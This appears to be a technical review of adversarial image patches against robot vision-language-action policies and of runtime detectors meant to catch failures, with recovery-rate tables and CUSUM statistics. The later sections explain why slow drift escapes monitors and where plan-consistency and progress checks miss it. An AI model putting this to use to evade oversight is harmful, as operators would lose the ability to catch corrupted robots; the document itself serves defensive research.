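An adversarial patch can make a run fail in two ways. It misleads the policy about the current scene, and the resulting wrong movements leave the gripper or the objects where the task is harder to finish. While the patch stays in view, both effects lower the success rate, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes.

Removing the patch leaves only the physical effect. OpenVLA-OFT computes each action chunk from the present observation alone, so it has no memory of earlier patched images. If the patch disappears just as a chunk ends, the next chunk is based on a true picture of a possibly bad situation. *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026) uses this to measure *recoverability*, the probability that the policy still completes the task from a given state once the corruption is gone:

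$$Q_\pi(s,H) = \Pr(\text{success within } H \text{ steps} \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{policy } \pi,\ \text{no patch})$$

Suppose the patch has pushed the gripper 15 mm to the left of its path towards the soup tin. If the policy steers back once it receives clean images and delivers the tin in the time left, the state was recoverable. The policy and the simulator are both deterministic in this test, so $Q$ is either 1 or 0 for a single state, and the percentages come from many runs.

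### When the patch takes effect

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced the attack method used to make all the patches. The method optimises a patch to move the image's latent vectors away from their clean values and to disrupt their match with the instruction's vectors, without aiming for any particular wrong movement. The researchers pasted the patch digitally into both camera views, where it covered about 5% of the picture. On LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA-OFT completed 91.0% of clean runs, 80.0% with a random patch of the same size in view and 9.0% with the adversarial patch in view throughout. The corresponding rates on LIBERO-Goal were 94.0%, 95.0% and 20.0%.

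A patch may be in view for some time before it changes the robot's actions much. The researchers therefore queried the policy twice at each chunk boundary, once with the patch and once without, and measured the deviation as the average absolute difference between the two outputs. They set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the deviations caused by the random patch. The attack's *onset* is the first boundary where the deviation exceeds this threshold and is still above it at the next boundary. The median onset was step 10, the first boundary tested, on LIBERO-Goal and step 58 on LIBERO-Long.

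### Restoring a run exactly

The researchers saved the state of each run at onset and again one, two and five chunks later. Five chunks are 40 steps, or two seconds of movement. They then restored each saved state, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for the steps remaining under the original limit. They only compared runs at the same boundary of the same task, so those runs had the same time left.

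This works only if a restored run continues exactly as the original would have. To check, the researchers restored states without changing anything else and required every later action, the final step and the outcome to match the original run. A standard LIBERO snapshot did not meet this requirement, because it omits three things:

- **The gripper controller's internal command.** Without it, the first action after restoring could change by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale.
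- **The observation at the moment of saving.** The policy needs the original camera images and joint readings for its first decision.
- **Variables that control the placement of fixtures and the rendering of the scene.** Without them, some pixels differed by up to 198 on a scale of 255, even though the saved physics state was identical.

A restored run could therefore have failed because a fixture had moved, which would have looked like lasting damage from the patch. Other researchers have had the same problem. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that one common version of LIBERO places fixtures with a random generator that the seed doesn't control. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), repeated resets of one simulator moved hinged or sliding fixtures by up to 1.3 cm, more than half the error that the soup-tin grasp tolerates. To prevent this,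 the study set the global random state before every reset and started a fresh simulator for each branch.

### Four comparison runs

A low recovery rate could have causes other than the optimised pattern. Covering part of the image might do as much harm, and so might two seconds of any errors of that size. The researchers ran four controls to test these explanations.

| Control | What the policy sees | Error that the researchers add to its actions |
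|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | None |
| Random patch | A patch of the same size and position, with random content | None |
| Random directions | Clean images | As large as the patch's deviation at that boundary, in a new direction each time |
| Fixed direction | Clean images | As large as the patch's deviation at that boundary, in one direction for the whole run |

For the last two controls, let $\rho_t$ be the average absolute deviation that the real patch caused at boundary $t$, and let $u$ be a random direction. The added error is

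$$\eta_t = \rho_t\,\frac{u}{m(u)}$$

where $m(u)$ is the average absolute value of the numbers in $u$. If the patch changed the action by an average of 0.1 at one boundary and 0.2 at the next, both controls add errors that average 0.1 and then 0.2. The fixed-direction control uses the same $u$ each time, while the other control draws a new one.

### How recovery fell with time

The table gives the share of runs that still succeeded after the patch, or the added error, had gone.

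| End of the corruption | Adversarial patch | Fixed direction | Random directions | Random patch | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO-Long** | | | | | |
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| One chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| Two chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Five chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| **LIBERO-Goal** | | | | | |
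| At onset | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 93 |
| One chunk later | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Two chunks later | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Five chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

The clean control succeeded every time. The policy fails 6% to 9% of complete clean runs, so the comparison evidently leaves out runs that the policy can't finish even when undisturbed.

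After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, 25 of the 69 patched runs recovered, compared with 60 for the fixed-direction control, a difference of 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The difference was positive on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and on nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and zero on the other, so a few fragile tasks don't explain it.

The policy still succeeded in 62 of the 69 runs on LIBERO-Long after two seconds of random errors as large as those the patch caused. The size of an action deviation is therefore a poor predictor of failure, at least for errors of this size and duration.

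On LIBERO-Long, some of the damage came before the measured onset. By then, 17 of the 77 patched runs were already beyond recovery, compared with 4 for the random patch. Before the onset, the deviation had never exceeded the threshold at two consecutive boundaries, and apart from isolated larger errors, it was no bigger than an ordinary random patch produces. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that small errors can build up unnoticed. On LIBERO-Goal, where the onset usually came at the first boundary, only 3 of 93 runs were beyond recovery at that point.

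The falling recovery rates don't show that the error grew faster over time. They would also fall if the gripper drifted at a constant speed, because it would eventually cross a limit beyond which clean images no longer help, such as the 24 mm in the earlier example. Recovery rates show how many runs have crossed that limit, so measuring the rate of drift would also require the gripper's distance from its clean path.

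### Why consistent errors are not the whole explanation

Errors in one direction add up faster than errors that partly cancel, and the adversarial patch's errors were more consistent in direction than the random patch's. On LIBERO-Long, the cosine similarity between deviations at consecutive boundaries averaged 0.813 for the adversarial patch (an angle of about 36 degrees) and 0.370 for the random patch (about 68 degrees). On LIBERO-Goal, the values were 0.699 and 0.241.

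The fixed-direction control counts against consistency as the explanation for the damage. Its errors kept the same direction, apart from any effect of the robot's action limits, and 87.0% of its runs still recovered on LIBERO-Long. It did only slightly more harm there than errors in random directions, a difference of two runs out of 69. On LIBERO-Goal the difference was seven runs out of 89. However, the test gives consistent errors little time to build up. If each of five chunks adds an equal error, consistent errors displace the gripper only about 2.2 times as far as random ones, and the policy corrects part of the displacement as it goes.

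In the patched runs and in both error controls, the robot executes the policy's clean response plus an error of the same average size. Apart from any effect of the limits on the robot's actions, the extra damage must therefore come from the direction of the patch's error, meaning which parts of the action it changes and how this varies with the state. *Beyond Patch Removal* doesn't identify the mechanism.

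One possibility is that errors of equal size moved the gripper by different distances. An average deviation of 0.1 over seven numbers could be 0.7 in the sideways displacement and zero elsewhere, which puts the position command off by 0.7, or it could be 0.1 in every number, which puts the position command off by about 0.17. A random direction usually spreads the error out, while a patch might concentrate it. A control with equal gripper displacement, rather than equal action deviation, would test this.

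The direction of the patch's push might also change as the arm moves, for instance so that it always points away from the tin. A push in one fixed direction would sometimes point towards the tin and help the arm reach it.

### Repeating the test on the original OpenVLA

The original OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, also suffered lasting damage. When the researchers removed the adversarial patch at onset, 29.4% of 34 runs recovered, compared with 55.9% for the random patch. When they removed the patches five chunks' worth of time later, the rates were 3.0% and 42.4% of 33 runs. Comparing the two patches accounts for the effect of covering part of the image, but the researchers did not repeat the two controls with added errors. The random patch was also far more harmful to this model.

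Because the two models share the same underlying network, the repeat shows that the effect doesn't depend on predicting actions in chunks, but not that unrelated policies behave the same way. The researchers generated every patch with the same attack method and tested only digital patches in a simulator. A printed patch changes its apparent shape as a camera moves, and fog or blur may push the arm in different directions, so these recovery rates shouldn't be applied to those cases.

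### Why the resumed runs failed

Every failed run ended at the step limit, and no object left the workspace. The researchers conclude that the patch mainly made the policy less able to finish in the time left and seldom made the scene irreversibly worse.

The timeouts are weak evidence for this, because failed LIBERO runs normally end that way. A soup tin lying on its side would also still be in the workspace. The contact data are more informative. On LIBERO-Long, the robot touched the scene for an average of 8.9 steps in patched runs, 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 in clean runs, so some patched runs may have disturbed the objects. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot made almost no contact in any condition, yet recovery fell to 39.3%, so the arm's position probably accounts for most of the loss there.

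The clean control proves that an undisturbed arm had enough time left to succeed, but a displaced arm may need longer, so some runs counted as unrecoverable could have been on their way to success. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the time limit on failed runs of π0.5 by replacing the time left with a fresh allowance equal to the median length of a successful run. The verdict on recoverability changed for 29 of 55 failures. This test was run before a fault in the simulated sensor noise was corrected, so the exact count is uncertain, but the choice of time limit clearly affects the verdict.

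### Intervening after a delay

*Beyond Patch Removal* also tested the effect of correcting the policy late, with the patch still in view. The correction used an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that changes how the policy responds to patched images. To train it, the researchers collected states from attacked runs in which the original policy succeeded if they removed the patch and failed if they didn't. The adapter learned to respond to the patched image of each state with the action the policy takes for the clean image.

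In the test, the original policy controlled the arm until one or five chunks after onset, when the researchers switched to the adapted policy. They used patches that were not in the training data. Each test had 26 runs on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal. The researchers trained each method three times. The table compares the adapter with three other kinds of training and with no intervention.

| Training | Long, after one chunk | Long, after five | Goal, after one chunk | Goal, after five |
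|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered colours and similar image changes | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches pasted onto demonstration images | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| States from one chunk after onset | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| States from one, two and five chunks after onset (the adapter) | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

A delay of four chunks, or 1.6 seconds, lowered the adapter's score by 26.9 percentage points on LIBERO-Long and 48.8 on LIBERO-Goal. The scores of the other two methods trained on patched images fell by similar amounts. None of the three was consistently best. The largest gap between them after one chunk on LIBERO-Long was 7.7 points, or two runs out of 26.

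Training only on states from ordinary demonstrations, with patches pasted in, worked about as well as training on states that the attack had caused. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to ignore the patch. There was no sign in this experiment that the adapter also learned to bring a displaced arm back.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the recovery rates after removal, because the patch remained in view and the researchers included only cases from which the original policy could recover on clean images. They also chose the switching times in advance, so the results assume that something else has already detected the attack.

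### Faults that end before the task does

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a fault in the robot's body instead of its images. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, they locked one joint of the arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task. A policy can therefore reach a state from which it fails even when its camera images are correct throughout.

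The joint-fault test has no matched controls, so it can't separate the effect of the fault's duration from the effect of the particular positions the robot ended up in. Those positions may well matter. In Jo and colleagues' plots, the robot's movements after random action noise looked clearly different from those after a locked joint. With one joint locked for the whole run, π0.5 completed from 0% to 86.9% of its tasks, depending on the joint.

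Their attempts to compensate for a permanently locked joint give some further evidence about accumulated displacement. One method used knowledge of which joint had locked to choose the achievable movement closest to each command, but π0.5's average success rate fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8%. Another method was trained on examples that steered the gripper back whenever it was more than 20 mm from a fault-free path, and it raised the average modestly, to 55.2%.

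Removing a disturbance is less informative when the policy has a memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the camera images of agents that keep an internal record of what they have seen. On four simulated control tasks, corrupting the first half of a run generally did more damage than corrupting the second half. One agent's average performance score was 0.68 when the first half was corrupted and 0.79 when the second half was, out of a maximum of 1. Early errors evidently have lasting effects, but these may persist in the agent's memory as well as in the position of its body.

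### Failures in which the disturbance stays

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved states without removing the disturbance. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on 481 altered versions of LIBERO-Spatial tasks, and it failed 66. From every chunk boundary in these failed runs, they restarted the policy at least four times with slight random noise in its actions. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success was at least 50%. In a replay check of the restored runs, all 3,000 replays reproduced the recorded joint positions exactly.

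Only 14 of the 66 failures contained any recoverable state, and in those the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. In the other 52, the policy had too little chance of success even from the earliest saved states, when the arm had not had time to drift far. Those 52 failures look more like a lasting inability to handle the altered scene than a gradual loss of recoverability. A run that fails with a late miss may therefore have been unrecoverable by the halfway point.

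Whether a failure was recoverable also depended on what the robot did next. In a scripted recovery, the arm stopped, released anything it held and drew back before the policy resumed control. With this script, 33 of the 66 failures contained a recoverable state. But for a version of the policy that the researchers had weakened with stronger action noise, the same script reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 out of 87. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark that starts policies from disturbed states, found that returning the robot to an earlier state with less accumulated deviation could improve recovery.

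A run doesn't always have a single point of no return. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 of the failures more closely, restarting 32 times from each state. When the policy simply continued, they found no clear case in which recoverability rose again after falling. With the scripted recovery, it rose again in eight of the 20, so a robot that was too late to recover at one moment could have a good chance a little later.

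## Why slow drift is statistically harder to detect

The delayed corrections in *Beyond Patch Removal* came at preset times. On a working robot, a *detector* has to find the problem first. This program monitors a signal, such as the gripper's movement at each step, and raises an alarm when the signal leaves its normal range. It has to distinguish drift from ordinary variation while there is still time to save the task.

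*BadVLA* inferred that a gradual failure is harder to detect than an abrupt one. This holds for only some detectors, depending largely on whether ordinary errors accumulate in the signal they monitor.

### False alarms, missed detections and latency

A *false alarm* is an alarm during normal operation. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the *false-alarm rate* as one divided by the average number of readings before a false alarm. A *missed detection* is a corrupted run without an alarm. In the soup tin example, an alarm after the gripper has closed on air is hardly better than no alarm. *Detection latency* is the time between the onset of the corruption or failure and the alarm.

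A more sensitive detector has a shorter latency but more false alarms, so its latency is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy signal rose by a tenth of the noise level at reading 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector found the change 60 readings later, but lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of this branch of statistics, Page proposed in 1954 to score a detector by its average time to a false alarm and its average time to detect a change that is present from the start.

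Even a low false-alarm rate per step adds up over a run. At 0.14% per step, a clean run of 100 steps has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, and a clean run of 600 steps has a 56% chance.

### Testing one step at a time

Suppose the gripper's sideways movement at each step differs from its normal value by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The errors follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. The detector raises an alarm when a single movement is more than 6 mm, or three standard deviations, too far to the left. Ordinary errors exceed this limit in 0.14% of steps.

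Now something pushes the gripper 8 mm to the left in one step. The detector misses this only if the random error is more than 2 mm to the right, so it catches the jump at once 84% of the time.

The detector would almost never miss a single jump of 20 mm, but a drift of 0.5 mm per step is much harder to catch. Random error must still add 5.5 mm to reach the 6 mm alarm threshold, so the alarm rate rises only from 0.14% to 0.30% per step. At step 40, the drift reaches 20 mm, the most the grasp tolerates, leaving the gripper as far off as the jump would. By then the detector has had an 11% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% in a normal run of the same length.

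Engineers call this test a *Shewhart chart* and use it widely in factory quality control. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to catch a change at the moment it happens. The chart's weakness is that it ignores all earlier readings.

### Adding up the evidence

A detector can instead add up the deviations. After $n$ steps, a drift of $d$ per step has contributed $nd$ to the sum. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $s\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one error. The drift therefore stands out more as time passes. If the alarm limit is again three standard deviations, the average sum reaches it when

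$$nd = 3s\sqrt{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{9s^2}{d^2}$$

With $s = 2$ mm and $d = 0.5$ mm, this happens at step 144, though individual runs may cross the limit earlier or later. But the gripper reaches the 20 mm tolerance at step 40, when the drift is only 1.6 standard deviations of the summed noise, and it is 72 mm off course by step 144.

The same calculation works for any tolerance $L$. The drift uses up the tolerance after $L/d$ steps, so the average sum gives a warning in time only if

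$$\frac{9s^2}{d^2} < \frac{L}{d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > \frac{9s^2}{L}$$

In the example, the drift has to exceed 1.8 mm per step to be detected before the grasp fails. Halving the drift doubles the time until the grasp fails but quadruples the time until the alarm. Reducing the noise helps a great deal, because the minimum detectable drift is proportional to the square of the noise. With noise of 1 mm, the minimum falls to 0.45 mm per step, and the average sum would reveal the 0.5 mm drift at step 36, shortly before the grasp fails.

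### The CUSUM algorithm

A plain sum is awkward to use in practice. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, points out that its variance grows with every step, so it wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong. A drift that begins at step 200 would have to stand out against 200 steps of old noise. The *cumulative sum* algorithm, or *CUSUM*, which Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by discarding old evidence. To watch for drift to the left, it works as follows:

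1. Start with a total of zero.
2. At each step, measure how far the movement deviates to the left of its normal value.
3. Subtract a small allowance $k$ from the deviation.
4. Add the result to the total, and set the total to zero if it is negative.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit $h$. Otherwise return to the second step.

As a formula, with $x_t$ as the deviation at step $t$,

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

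The table shows five steps with an allowance of 0.25 mm. The deviations are illustrative.

| Step | Deviation to the left | After subtracting the allowance | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 mm | 1.85 mm | 1.85 mm |
| 2 | −0.6 mm | −0.85 mm | 1.00 mm |
| 3 | −3.0 mm | −3.25 mm | 0 (not −2.25 mm) |
| 4 | 1.5 mm | 1.25 mm | 1.25 mm |
| 5 | 2.4 mm | 2.15 mm | 3.40 mm |

In a normal run, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Only a drift larger than the allowance can push it up steadily. After an alarm, the step after the total was last zero is an estimate of when the drift began. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects drift to the right. Running both roughly doubles the false-alarm rate.

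The best allowance is half the drift one wants to catch, which is 0.25 mm for a drift of 0.5 mm. With this choice, Bourazas notes, CUSUM detects that drift sooner on average than any other test with the same average time to a false alarm. The limit $h$ sets the false-alarm rate. Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average number of steps before an alarm:

$$N \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

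Here $k$ and $h$ are in standard deviations of the noise. An allowance of 0.125 (0.25 mm) and a limit of 12.1 (24.2 mm) give about 740 steps between false alarms, the same as the single-step test. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the average latency for a drift of $\delta$ standard deviations per step. For the 0.5 mm drift, this latency is about 75 steps, compared with 336 for the single-step test. CUSUM is more than four times as fast, but its average detection still comes 35 steps too late.

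*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, lists average times to an alarm for both tests. The table converts the chapter's values to noise of 2 mm and adds the step at which a steady drift of each size passes 20 mm. Both tests check for deviations in either direction, and the CUSUM is tuned to a drift of 2 mm per step.

| Extra movement per step | Single-step test | CUSUM | Drift passes 20 mm |
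|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 steps (false alarm) | 465 steps (false alarm) | Never |
| 1 mm | 155 steps | 38 steps | Step 20 |
| 2 mm | 44 steps | 10.4 steps | Step 10 |
| 4 mm | 6.3 steps | 4.0 steps | Step 5 |
| 8 mm | 1.2 steps | 2.0 steps | Step 3 |

CUSUM raises an alarm too late at 1 mm, at about the time of the failure at 2 mm, and in time at 4 mm. These results agree well with the 1.8 mm from the simpler calculation. At 8 mm, the single-step test is faster than CUSUM. According to both courses, engineers often run the two tests together.

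A cleverer algorithm would not change this picture much. Xie and colleagues describe a lower limit on the average latency of any detector, for a change at the least favourable moment. For a steady drift in independent bell-curve noise, it is approximately

$$\frac{2s^2\,|\ln \alpha|}{d^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. The 9 in the earlier formula has become $2|\ln\alpha|$, but latency still grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the drift. The limit is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. At one false alarm in 740 steps it would give about 211 steps, and CUSUM needs only 75, so the formula is a guide to how latency scales and not to its exact value here.

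### When ordinary errors do not pile up

If nothing corrected the random errors in this example, they would typically displace the gripper by 12.6 mm after 40 steps, and 11% of clean runs would be more than 20 mm off course. That is implausible, because the best policies complete nearly all clean LIBERO runs. Either their step errors are much smaller than 2 mm or feedback cancels most of them.

Suppose that the policy corrects a tenth of its ordinary position error at each step, but the corrupted image hides the 0.5 mm drift from it. The ordinary error then levels off at a standard deviation of

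$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 4.6\ \text{mm}$$

A step too far to the left now tends to be followed by a correction to the right, so the sum of the deviations no longer wanders. The detector can keep its limit at three standard deviations, or 13.8 mm. The drift reaches that at step 28, which leaves 12 steps before the grasp is lost. (If the policy could also see the drift, it would hold the gripper about 5 mm off course. There would usually be no alarm, and no need for one.)

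A trusted reference path helps even more. A factory arm that repeats one movement might have a verified recording of it, and the encoders in its joints measure the gripper's actual position regardless of what the camera shows. If each comparison with the reference has an independent error of 2 mm, a limit of 6 mm is enough.

| What happens to ordinary errors | Alarm limit | 0.5 mm drift reaches the limit | Drift passes 20 mm |
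|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | Grows with time | Step 144 | Step 40 |
| The policy corrects a tenth per step | 13.8 mm | Step 28 | Step 40 |
| A trusted reference path is available | 6 mm | Step 12 | Step 40 |

In the last two cases, the condition for raising the alarm in time does not depend on the drift's speed. If the position error has a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the average path crosses the alarm limit before it uses up the tolerance whenever $3\sigma < L$. Slower drift gives the defender more time after the alarm, because the time left is $(L - 3\sigma)/d$. With the trusted reference, that is 28 steps for a drift of 0.5 mm per step and 140 steps for 0.1 mm per step, while a sudden 20 mm jump leaves no time.

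The reference has to be independent of the corrupted image. If the detector compares the arm with the path the policy plans from that image, the reference drifts along with the arm and the difference stays near zero.

A failure can also be gradual in one signal and abrupt in another. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' patch, for instance, changed the commands abruptly, while the gap between the paths would have widened only gradually. In such a run, a detector that monitors the gripper's position has to find a slow drift, but the change would be sudden if the detector could compare each command with the command for a clean image.

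### What makes a real robot harder to monitor

In the examples, normal movement is assumed to be known. But human demonstrators reach for the same tin by different routes, and a policy trained on their recordings may too. If good runs vary around the average path with a standard deviation of 7 mm, an alarm set at three standard deviations triggers only at 21 mm, so it misses a 20 mm drift even when the average path is known exactly. The limit can be tighter near the tin, where good runs must converge, but by then little time is left to intervene.

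Each action in a drifting run also looks plausible by itself, and only the repetition is unusual. Demonstrators routinely move an extra 0.5 mm to the left, and a safety filter that checks each command against a permitted range or speed would allow all 40 commands.

A new task can shift the baseline. Suppose a detector has learned its normal values on other tasks, and the new task needs the arm to move 0.5 mm further left at each step. The sum of the deviations rises exactly as it would with a harmful drift. The detector could keep updating its baseline, for instance to the average of the last 20 steps, but then it would also come to treat real drift as normal. Twenty steps after a steady drift began, the average deviation from the baseline would be back at zero.

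Errors on a real arm may not be independent either, since all the actions in one chunk can share an error. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to average 200 steps between false alarms averages only 38 when each deviation carries over half of the previous one. The usual remedy is to predict each deviation from the ones before it and apply CUSUM to the residuals. This restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't make the drift easier to detect. With the same carry-over and the same 2 mm of noise per step, the plain sum in the earlier example would need about 430 steps instead of 144.

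This section has so far assumed that drift begins at its full rate. If errors compound, the extra movement per step may instead start near zero and grow, which makes the drift even harder to detect. The evidence cited here comes from tests that did not involve robots. In *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two standard methods each reported a single change near the middle of a gradual transition, much later than a method designed to find where such transitions begin. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) found the longest detection delays for the more gradual changes and the shortest for sudden, complete ones, and attributes this to how small the gradual changes were. The method in *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) was less likely to detect gradual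 changes in company records than sudden ones, partly for a reason specific to that method, which has to find both the start and the end of a transition.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) proved in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that some systems that are unstable without feedback can deviate harmfully in ways that no anomaly detector can reliably distinguish from normal operation.

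LIBERO records a failure only at timeout, so an alarm that comes after the robot's mistake can still look early. For example, in a run with a limit of 220 steps, the gripper might miss the tin it should close on at step 40. An alarm at step 144 would come 76 steps before the recorded failure but 104 steps after the miss.

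## What runtime detectors catch, and how early

The CUSUM examples assumed a detector that tracks the gripper's movement at every step. Most detectors for VLAs instead monitor whether the policy's successive plans agree, whether the task is on schedule, or whether the vectors inside the network look normal. A slow gripper drift can change one of these signals immediately and leave another unchanged.

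### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy that predicts ten actions but executes only five before replanning has two plans for the next five steps. If the two plans differ widely, the policy may be failing.

Sentinel (Agia and colleagues, 2024) was an early monitor of this kind. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sentinel's action check, STAC, samples many possible plans at each moment and compares their distributions over the steps they share. Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about the camera images. Sampling many plans takes time, and STAC was too slow to run live with 32 samples in that paper's tests.

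Their own check, *action chunk consistency*, needs only the plans that the policy makes anyway. For each axis, it calculates

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{average gap between the two plans}}{\text{distance the new plan covers}}$$

and averages the result over the three axes. A gap of 2 mm counts as 0.05 when the gripper is about to move 40 mm, but as 0.5 when it is about to move 4 mm, because the same gap matters more in slow, precise work. Policies sometimes change their plans in good runs too, so the score carries over nine tenths of its previous value and adds a tenth of the new inconsistency.

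This check barely detects a steady drift. Suppose a corrupted image adds 0.5 mm to the left at every step. After ten steps, the old plan puts the gripper 5 mm to the left. The new plan starts 2.5 mm to the left after step 5, adds another 2.5 mm and reaches the same place, so the two plans agree even though the arm is drifting. They disagree only once, when the corruption begins and the old plan still comes from a clean image. The average gap is then 1.5 mm, which smoothing reduces to 0.15 mm.

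The check also works only when plans overlap. OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight actions of each chunk in its usual simulation tests, so its plans have no overlapping actions to compare.

Some policies act very consistently even as they fail. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained detectors only on the inconsistency and size of a policy's actions. It scored them by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failing moment receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance. On new tasks, the two versions of the detector reached 0.73 and 0.76 with the policy π0-FAST, but only 0.31 and 0.42 with π0, both below chance. This is probably because π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, while π0-FAST more often swung about.

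### Falling behind schedule

A robot that repeats a failed grasp stops making progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested whether the vectors inside a VLA reveal how much of the task remains. They labelled each moment of a successful run with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates this share from the vectors in one layer of π0.5. In a new run, the monitor compares the estimate with the normal schedule:

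$$\text{delay}_t = \text{estimated share left} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If $\mu$ is 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate that 65% remains gives a delay of 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when the delay exceeds a threshold, and it ignores runs that are ahead of schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end.

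A progress monitor is better suited to detecting a stuck robot than a drifting one. A gripper that slides 0.5 mm to the left at each step still approaches the soup tin at normal speed, so the monitor's progress estimate may well rise as expected until the grasp fails. The experiments did not test this case.

Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that some failures are hard to detect. When a real robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling, the probe's AUROC was 0.26. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the vectors much. That can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained only on other tasks averaged 0.84 on the same pouring task. Both figures are uncertain because each task had only 20 runs.

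### Unusual vectors inside the network

A corrupted image reaches the network before it affects the arm, so a detector that monitors the latent representation could in principle raise an alarm before any drift. The second detector in *VLA-FAIL* compares the latent vectors just before the action output with those from the policy's training data. For a vector $f$, it calculates the *Mahalanobis distance*, squared:

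$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training vector and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the training vectors vary together. If each vector had only one number, $D$ would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. With several numbers, $D$ also depends on how they vary together. If two numbers normally rise and fall together, a high value of one with a low value of the other produces a large distance, even if each value is common on its own.

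Seligmann and colleagues calculate this separately for each position in the action chunk and use the largest value. For policies that generate actions from random noise, they always use the same noise sample, so that changes in the score come from the observation.

The full system raises an alarm if either the distance or the inconsistency is too high. In tests on six real tasks, the inconsistency check did well when the robot moved jerkily in unfamiliar situations. The distance check tended to do better when the policy repeated an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. Together, the checks added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each plan. They can still miss a policy that confidently stops or fails to follow its instruction.

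SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns from failures. A small network takes the VLA's latent vectors at every step and outputs a failure score, as Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues explain in *SAFECAST* (2026). Each training run has a single label, success or failure, which SAFE applies to every step. If a robot works normally for 200 steps and then drops a tin, those 200 steps are still labelled as failure. This labelling may be less misleading for a drift caused by a corrupted image, because the cause of the failure is already present in the early steps.

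*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels differently. It trains the score to peak higher in each failed run than in any successful run paired with it. It also treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and trains the average score to be higher after that point than before it. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, the resulting detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs) was 83.4% for OpenVLA and 89.2% for π0, compared with 77.5% and 80.1% for the better version of SAFE. Training towards one sharp rise suits failures with a clear beginning, but it is not yet known whether it also suits drift that has no clear beginning.

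Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several detectors on the same runs of π0.5, including two not yet described. FIPER detects unfamiliar images and measures how much sampled plans vary, while FAIL-Detect measures how far the latent vectors are from those in successful runs. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Signal | Detector | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
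|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | FIPER, image part | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Actions | STAC | 0.48 | 0.48 |
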